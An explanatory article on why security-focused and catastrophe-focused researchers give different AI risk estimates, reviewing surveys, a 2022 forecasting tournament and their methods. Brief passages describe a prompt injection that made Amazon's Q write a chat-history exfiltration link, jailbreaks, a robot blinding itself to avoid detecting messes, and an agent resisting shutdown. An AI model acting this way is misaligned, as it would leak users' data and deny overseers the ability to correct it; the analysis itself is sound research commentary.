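# Why security-focused and catastrophe-focused AI researchers reach different risk estimates

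## Who are the two groups, and what does a risk estimate state?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) give very different estimates of the harm that AI systems could cause or help people cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, begins with two computer scientists at opposite ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which researchers informally call "P(doom)", at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The estimates seem to differ partly by what researchers work on. Those who study attacks on AI systems, or attacks that use them, tend to discuss breaches, fraud and damaged infrastructure, while those who study catastrophe often give sizeable probabilities that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

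### The work each group does

Security-focused researchers mainly study how attackers could exploit AI systems or use them to do harm, and how to defend against this. Many work in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and data that attackers craft to make a model fail. An attacker might slip bad examples into a model's training data, or alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Chatbots can also be attacked in new ways. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who showed that planted text could make Amazon's Q assistant write a link that sent the chat history to the attacker when a user clicked it.

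Other security-focused researchers look for exploitable flaws in ordinary software, or study how much AI helps the people who exploit them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, splits cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI affects each one. Forecasts in this field are mostly about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the National Academies expect attackers to gain first, because AI reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack takes, but say investment could later shift the advantage to defenders.

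Catastrophe-focused researchers mainly study how advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of their work concerns misaligned goals, where a system pursues something other than what its makers meant. Qi and colleagues give the simple example of a robot that has to keep a room free of messes and disables its own vision so that it never finds one. Researchers worry more about misaligned goals as systems become more capable. If an agent learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down because a shutdown would interrupt its task, that is a small step towards loss of control, where AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct them. Catastrophe-focused researchers also study misuse, which is deliberate harm that people cause with the help of AI, when it could kill on a very large scale. Engineered epidemics are the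 standard example.

### Safety and security

AI risk research is commonly divided into AI safety and AI security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. By their definitions, a safe system avoids causing unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, while a secure system withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore always involves an adversary, an asset the adversary wants and a vulnerability that gives access to it.

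Their illustration comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob can tell if noise has garbled it. The checksum works well against noise but does nothing against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and computes a fresh checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

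The two fields have separate institutions as well as separate tools. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation excluded work on securing systems "against adversaries" from its program on safe machine learning, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defenses against such attacks through its own program. They also counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama language models.

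They describe a dispute over "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to answer questions it should refuse, such as how to build a bomb. Researchers keep finding them, and critics reply that the answers are naive and would not help a real bomber. To someone with a security outlook, this misses the point, because the guardrail was supposed to block the answers and failed. A security-focused researcher can therefore think, without contradiction, that a system is badly broken and that it has done moderate harm so far. This means readers cannot infer a researcher's estimate of the damage from an alarming paper about a vulnerability.

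The catastrophe-focused and security-focused groups match poorly with the categories of safety and security, even though Lin and colleagues place existential threats under safety. Their definition of safety also includes biased medical software and self-driving cars that misread the road, which are not the main focus of either group. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen is a security problem, because the terrorist is a deliberate adversary, yet catastrophe-focused researchers have made such misuse one of their central topics.

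Some people belong to both groups. Dawn Song, a co-author of the paper by Qi and colleagues, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other signatories include Ian Goodfellow, whose early work on adversarial examples helped found adversarial machine learning, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Nicholas Carlini, who has built attacks that extract training data from language models, co-wrote a research agenda for machine learning safety with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Yampolskiy founded a cybersecurity laboratory. None of these facts reveals a person's risk estimate. The statement contains no probability, and a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

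### The four parts of an estimate

A usable risk estimate must specify an event, a deadline, what counts as the cause, and what, if anything, the forecaster should assume about the world. People who argue about "AI risk" often leave out two or three of these. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

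The choice of event usually affects a risk estimate the most, and the same word can refer to very different events. A global catastrophe is an event that kills, within a few years, more than 10% of the people alive, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, sets the period at five years. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a "catastrophic" outcome can be a million deaths, or $100 billion in damage with no deaths. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so about five years of losses at that rate would reach $100 billion.

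An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines "never recovers" as at least a million years in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below one million. The collapse has to begin before 2100. A future in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live in comfort would not qualify under this definition, but it might well qualify under a much-cited 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later survey that adapted the question. The original question has no deadline. It asks about "future AI advances",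 so respondents had to decide how far ahead to look.

It is hard to say which harms AI caused because AI is rarely the only cause. If criminals use a chatbot to write part of the code for an attack they would have tried anyway, one forecaster will count the damage as caused by AI and another will not. The conditions a forecast assumes can matter just as much. A probability that assumes some other event has happened is called a conditional forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

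A hypothetical researcher, Ines, illustrates how much these choices can change an estimate even when the underlying beliefs stay the same. Ines thinks that each year from 2027 on carries a 3% chance of an AI-related attack or failure that does $100 billion in damage, and that in half of those cases the harm would not have happened without AI. She gives an 80% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2100. If it does, she sees a 5% chance that people permanently lose control of it before 2100, and if they lose control, a 10% chance that humanity dies out by 2100. She sees no other way for AI to end humanity. If AI surpasses people by 2030, she raises the 5% to 20% because there would be little time to prepare.

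| What someone asks Ines | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in AI-related damage by the end of 2050 | 1 − 0.97²⁴ | 52% |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 1 − 0.97⁴ | 11% |
| The same, by the end of 2050, counting only harm that needed AI | 1 − 0.985²⁴ | 30% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | 0.8 × 0.05 | 4% |
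| Extinction by 2100, if AI surpasses people by 2030 | 0.2 × 0.1 | 2% |

Her answers to the first and fourth questions differ by a factor of 130. If the first answer appeared in a security conference talk and the fourth in a newspaper, people could easily think they came from two researchers who disagree.

People who disagree can also give the same estimate for one outcome. Suppose a colleague shares all of Ines's beliefs, except that the colleague puts the chance of losing control at 50% instead of 5%. They would give the same estimate for $100 billion in damage, but their estimates for extinction would differ tenfold, at 0.4% for Ines and 4% for the colleague.

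The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecasts of four leading language models on September 10, 2026. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, it was 8.5% by 2050. On the assumption that AI would progress faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the 2030 probability rose by a factor of 1.42. These figures are weak evidence about the true risk, since the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050 alone, but they show how much the wording of a question changes the answer when the forecasters and the date stay the same.

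### Three explanations and what each predicts

Disciplinary background is one possible explanation for why security-focused and catastrophe-focused researchers seem so far apart. On this view, people absorb from their training a sense of which dangers are real and which arguments deserve weight. If so, estimates should differ by field of training even when everyone answers the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers a version of this explanation, reporting that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because familiarity raises concern, but it could also be because worried people seek out the ideas.

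According to the time horizon explanation, both groups expect serious trouble from AI eventually, but one expects it much sooner. If so, the gap between their estimates should shrink as the deadline moves further out, say from 2100 to 3000. Very short deadlines make a poor test because both groups will give numbers near zero.

The remaining explanation is that the two groups use different threat models. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means, to what, and with what capabilities. Security-focused researchers typically start from a human attacker with a target and a budget, while catastrophe-focused researchers may start from an AI system that is itself the adversary. If the groups picture different dangers when they hear "AI risk", their estimates should converge once the question specifies the harm, for example an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. If a wide gap remained,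 that would count against this explanation.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence for telling them apart is indirect, because the main studies do not compare security-focused researchers with catastrophe-focused ones. They compare domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. (The term first referred to the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The company Good Judgment now certifies others.) The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, but has no separate category for security. Rosenberg and colleagues compared eleven domain experts concerned about AI, recommended by the funder Open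 Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, with eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They recruited participants for their opposing views, so the size of the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of the gap between typical researchers.

The comparison is still useful because the concerned experts resemble the catastrophe-focused group fairly closely. The predictions about deadlines and specified harms also depend more on the question than on who answers it, so any two groups that disagree widely about extinction by 2100 can provide a first test of them. The effect of background is harder to test this way. But superforecasters have no single field in common, so if they also give low estimates of extinction, security training cannot be the only thing that leads to low estimates.

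## How far apart are the estimates in surveys?

People who work on existential risk give a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. AI researchers in general give about 5%. There is no known comparable estimate for security-focused researchers, because surveys of people in security mostly cover harm to organizations over the next year or so. Any estimate of their views therefore relies partly on public statements, which are much weaker evidence than a survey.

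### Catastrophe-focused researchers and AI researchers in general

The 25% comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of that field. In February 2026 the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. The mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, nine people gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%.

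The attendees interpreted the question differently. It did not mention AI, and one attendee was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The 25% therefore does not mean a one-in-four chance that everyone dies.

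The 5% figure comes from an older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people responded. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The version about "future AI advances", with no deadline, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version with a 100-year limit had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The version about people failing to control advanced AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

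That last result is odd because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group's estimates are not very precise if it gave the narrower event twice the probability. The estimated dates were similarly inconsistent. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could outdo people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, they gave an even chance only by 2116.

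The 100-year version is the closest match to the summit question. The summit median is five times the AI researchers' median on that version, and the summit mean is about 2.4 times theirs. The ratio of the means is smaller because a minority of AI researchers gave very large numbers. On a related question about the effects of machines that surpass people at everything, one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So roughly a tenth of the field was as worried as the typical summit attendee. The least worried attendee was as worried as the typical researcher. Some of the difference could come from the questions, since the summit question covered every cause of extinction and the AI Impacts question covered only AI.

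The 2023 figures are best read as a record of what respondents thought then, and it is hard to say how their answers would have changed since. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, but the median answers about extinction did not change. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon", and the group does not seem to have published them since.

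### When researchers name their own worries

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey that included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

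Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the headlines about extinction misrepresent the field. That seems right about the headlines, but the 3.4% for existential risk depends on narrow categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and many people would file all of these under catastrophe. Together with existential risk they come to at most 10.4%, since one answer could fall under up to three categories. On the security side, malicious use, security vulnerabilities (1.2%) and fraud (0.9%) come to at most 12.7%. On this broader count, the typical worries of the two groups are about equally common among AI researchers, and most researchers worry more about something else. The count is rough because a fear of terrorists with engineered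 viruses, for example, would be counted as "malicious use" but belongs on both sides.

The two surveys are compatible, even though half of AI researchers gave extinction at least a 5% chance in one and 3.4% named it as their main worry in the other. Someone who thinks that extinction has a 5% chance and is decades away, and that fake videos are already swinging elections, can reasonably name fake videos as their main worry. The respondents in 2023 seem to have felt this way too. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%.

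Researchers' main worries also varied with what they expected from the technology. About half of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### What surveys ask people in security

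The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a report on the security profession, draws on 804 usable survey responses from 92 countries, collected between August and October 2025. Of these, 316 came from chief information security officers, the executives who run an organization's defenses. About 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year, and 87% picked AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

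The respondents were worried about dangers far less severe than extinction. Their top concern about generative AI was data leaks, at 34%, followed by attackers' growing capabilities, at 29%. A year earlier, the World Economic Forum had found attackers' capabilities ahead by 47% to 22%. In the Forum's ranking of risks to their own organizations, security chiefs put ransomware first and supply chain disruption second, as they had the year before. Chief executives put fraud first and AI vulnerabilities second.

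None of this shows what these people think about catastrophe. A security chief who gives AI a 30% chance of ending humanity would still rank ransomware first, because ransomware could shut the company down next month. The respondents are also mostly executives, and few would count as security-focused researchers.

The Institute for Security and Technology came closest to asking a security audience how likely an AI catastrophe is, in a survey of 111 national security experts that Tkeshelashvili and Verma describe in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% judged an "AI-induced catastrophe" to be at least as likely as the highest risk they would accept to keep the US ahead in AI. Because respondents compared the risk with their own limits, the result doesn't give a probability. Someone who would accept a 1% risk and estimates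 2% counts the same as someone who would accept 20% and estimates 40%.

Still, the result is some evidence against the view that a career in security makes people dismiss catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, supported the survey, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to take part. On the other hand, Tkeshelashvili notes that developers lost control of frontier models in several cybersecurity incidents after the survey closed, and expects that these incidents would have influenced the answers.

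Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to a number. Between September and November 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. The 272 participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave an average probability of 21% that AI would cause catastrophic harm of this kind within five years. For misaligned AI the figure was about 17%. At a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, the bar for catastrophe was far below extinction. But the people who knew about attacks were at least as alarmed about their own subject as the people who knew about misalignment were about theirs. (Some participants will have rated both.)

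The format may have pushed these numbers up. Each participant divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would put 20 on catastrophic. Even when participants assumed that governments and companies would take sensible precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks in the study.

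No two of these populations have answered the same question:

| Who answered | When | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 3,718 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
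| AI risk experts who know about weapons and cyberattacks | September–November 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar within five years | Mean 21% |
| 111 national security experts | Published September 2026 | "AI-induced catastrophe" | 61% at or above their own threshold |
| 804 security leaders and other professionals | August–October 2025 | Concerns about generative AI for 2026 | Data leaks first, at 34% |

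### Selection, wording and refusals

Nearly everyone who attends a summit on existential risk is already concerned about it, because few people devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, and those who look into it and come away unworried mostly work on something else. Non-specialist audiences can be even more worried. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median member of a Harvard audience chose the 40–60% range before the event, about twice the summit median and ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend.

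People who study a risk closely may be worried by what they have learned, so selection does not make the summit estimates wrong. But it would create a wide gap between summit attendees and almost anyone else even if training, deadlines and threat models did not affect anyone's judgment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the Delphi study, since experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, especially about their own specialty.

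Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the wording of AI Impacts' questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. His criticism of those questions is reasonable, but they do not explain the 5%, because the three questions about extinction do not make that assumption and their medians were at least as high.

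A more general worry is that asking people for a probability of extinction suggests to them that the probability is worth stating. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues provides some evidence for this. One group of college graduates first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the plain question.

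Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in the FAQ that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how such a person would get to 5%. Grace adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas they should give lower ones if reflection shrank the estimate. This is a good answer to the idea that researchers secretly mean one in a million. It is less convincing against the possibility that some respondents may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might have written 1% if asked differently.

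O'Donovan and colleagues object to such surveys altogether, arguing that they treat AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain the researchers are. Grace mostly concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks the questions are still worth asking because people used to reassure the public that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses show that this is false.

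AI Impacts got responses from only 15% of the researchers it reached. If many of the rest didn't respond because they thought the premise silly, the median is too high. Dietterich read the questions and declined. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she does not usually reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work.

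AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also points out that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have left when extinction came up. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no obvious reason to seek out such a survey, also gave a median of 5%. These points don't account for people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and closed the page. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Twelve answered, and two mentioned harm they expected such research to do. The group guesses that such objections could account for about 10% of non-respondents, and suspects the real share is lower.

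By a rough calculation, the headline median would still be 5% if a tenth of the non-respondents were objectors who would have answered zero. AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses, and 15,681 of those people did not respond, so these objectors would make up 8.5% of the whole group. If everyone else would have answered much as the actual respondents did, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which AI Impacts reports is also 5%. A third of all the researchers AI Impacts reached would have to be such objectors to lower the median to the present lower quartile.

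The same doubt applies more strongly to the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed represent about 4% of the people they invited. They assume there was some self-selection, but nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the share who named existential risk.

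## What did a forecasting tournament find, and who has been right so far?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions resolved so far, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the rest.

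The tournament improves on the surveys because everyone answered the same carefully defined questions and then argued with people who disagreed. But like the other main studies, it had no separate group of security researchers, so it provides only indirect evidence about their views.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

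The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy, who later used its results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Every participant had to forecast the main risks, such as the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Each also got a random selection of shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

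Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million words.

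For short-run questions, the organizers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. A common one penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

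Such a rule can't motivate anyone to think harder about 2100, because nobody will collect the money. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments work poorly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organizers therefore added reciprocal scoring. For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored well if those predictions were close.

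The idea is that if a group reasons well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer yourself. This depends on the group, since someone guessing what a random passer-by thinks about a complicated question might sensibly answer 50%. Karger's team tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, who forecast short-run questions in three groups of 500. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people with no incentive. This is decent evidence that the method works on questions where superforecasters have a track record, but they have none on human extinction.

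The tournament also rewarded persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

### What each group predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes. The medians for AI come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. "Extinction" here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

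| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

The AI rows include only AI experts, while the other two include experts of every kind. The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey and far below the 25% median at the summit on existential security. So the tournament probably understates the gap between superforecasters and the most worried catastrophe-focused researchers.

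The institute found that the groups disagreed most about AI, but AI stands out more in percentage points than in ratios. The nuclear experts put the probability of extinction through nuclear war at about 0.5%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.07%. That gap is less than half a percentage point, but the experts' figure is about seven times as high, nearly the same ratio as for AI. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm from extinction, because the results for AI will differ about eightfold. To judge whether the risk exceeds 1%, a reader needs the absolute probability.

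For extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, the groups gave nearly the same estimate, about 0.004%. This counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply be more alarmed about everything. For asteroids, both groups could start from a base rate, a record of how often impacts have happened in the past. AI has no comparable record, so people have to rely much more on judgment, and the groups' estimates differed.

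Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. If estimates of AI risk depended only on what people knew about AI, they shouldn't correlate much with the same people's estimates of nuclear risk. Karger suggests that participants differ in how fragile they think the world is, and that some may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about risks in general. A third possibility is that people who expect rapid AI progress also expect AI to make pandemics and wars more likely. The tournament data can't distinguish between these explanations, but all three make it harder to attribute the gap in AI risk estimates to technical knowledge alone.

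Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk, but they still thought it was worth reducing. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. AI also came first when they assigned 100 new researchers. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear war in total but was more neglected.

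### Four months of argument

Few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

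The limited convergence came only from the experts. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, which moved it further from the experts' view. Karger says the experts may have responded to arguments or to news during those months. Karger also warns against trusting the statistical test for convergence, because it treats forecasts as independent although participants had talked to each other. Many experts left before the end, which makes the first and last stages harder to compare.

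Some of the arguments were not very good. Karger recalls experts citing the estimates in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, and superforecasters replying that this was just one philosopher's opinion. On other questions, people pointed out facts that their opponents had missed, and the opponents revised their forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation. Months of sharing evidence should have brought participants closer together if they weighed all of it methodically, but not if they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People can look for confirmation most freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and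 overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Both observations fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence that the worried participants were wrong. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much other people agree is a mistake about their opinions, and it would imply a mistake about AI only if those opinions were right.

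The same problem affects the finding that participants who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth in each group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. If skill at this task reflects skill at long-range forecasting, the low estimates deserve extra weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Hadshar and the institute also note that superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than skill at predicting events.

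### Criticisms, and how the organizers answer them

The participants were volunteers, and the experts among them were an unusual group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger also thinks they were younger than the experts most readers would picture. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that joining was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts for fun. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that AI could end humanity.

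Karger agrees that this was a convenience sample and doesn't claim it represents experts in general. Selection could also have biased the sample the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise would be dull. Karger is not very concerned about bias among the experts, since their answers resemble those in earlier studies. This is only partly reassuring, because those studies also relied on volunteers and could share the same bias.

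Also, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger accepts that this was a serious problem for measuring changes of mind, but argues that it matters less for the final medians, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either. This is a reasonable guess about the dropouts, but it doesn't show whether the people who joined were typical of their fields.

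Another complaint is that participants never engaged deeply with the arguments about AI. They had to divide their attention among dozens of questions about several dangers. One participant who commented on the announcement spent about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, waited more than a week for most feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted calls to find the source of disagreements and doubted that comment threads were enough.

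Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some of them excellent, but said others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". The reply to Rodriguez and Harris is that critics can always ask for more engagement, and that the tournament already had more than any comparable study before it. Karger would still ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure. The later study by Rosenberg and colleagues provides a better answer, because its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI and still converged very little. Thin discussion probably made the tournament's arguments worse, but it's unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagreed.

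The incentives on long-run questions were also weak. The headline medians are participants' own beliefs, and nobody was paid for getting those right. The organizers paid for predictions of other people's answers and analyzed them separately. One advantage is that participants could state unusual views without losing money. But on the questions that matter most here, they had hardly more financial reason to be careful than survey respondents do. They did have months of discussion, and they knew teammates would read their reasons.

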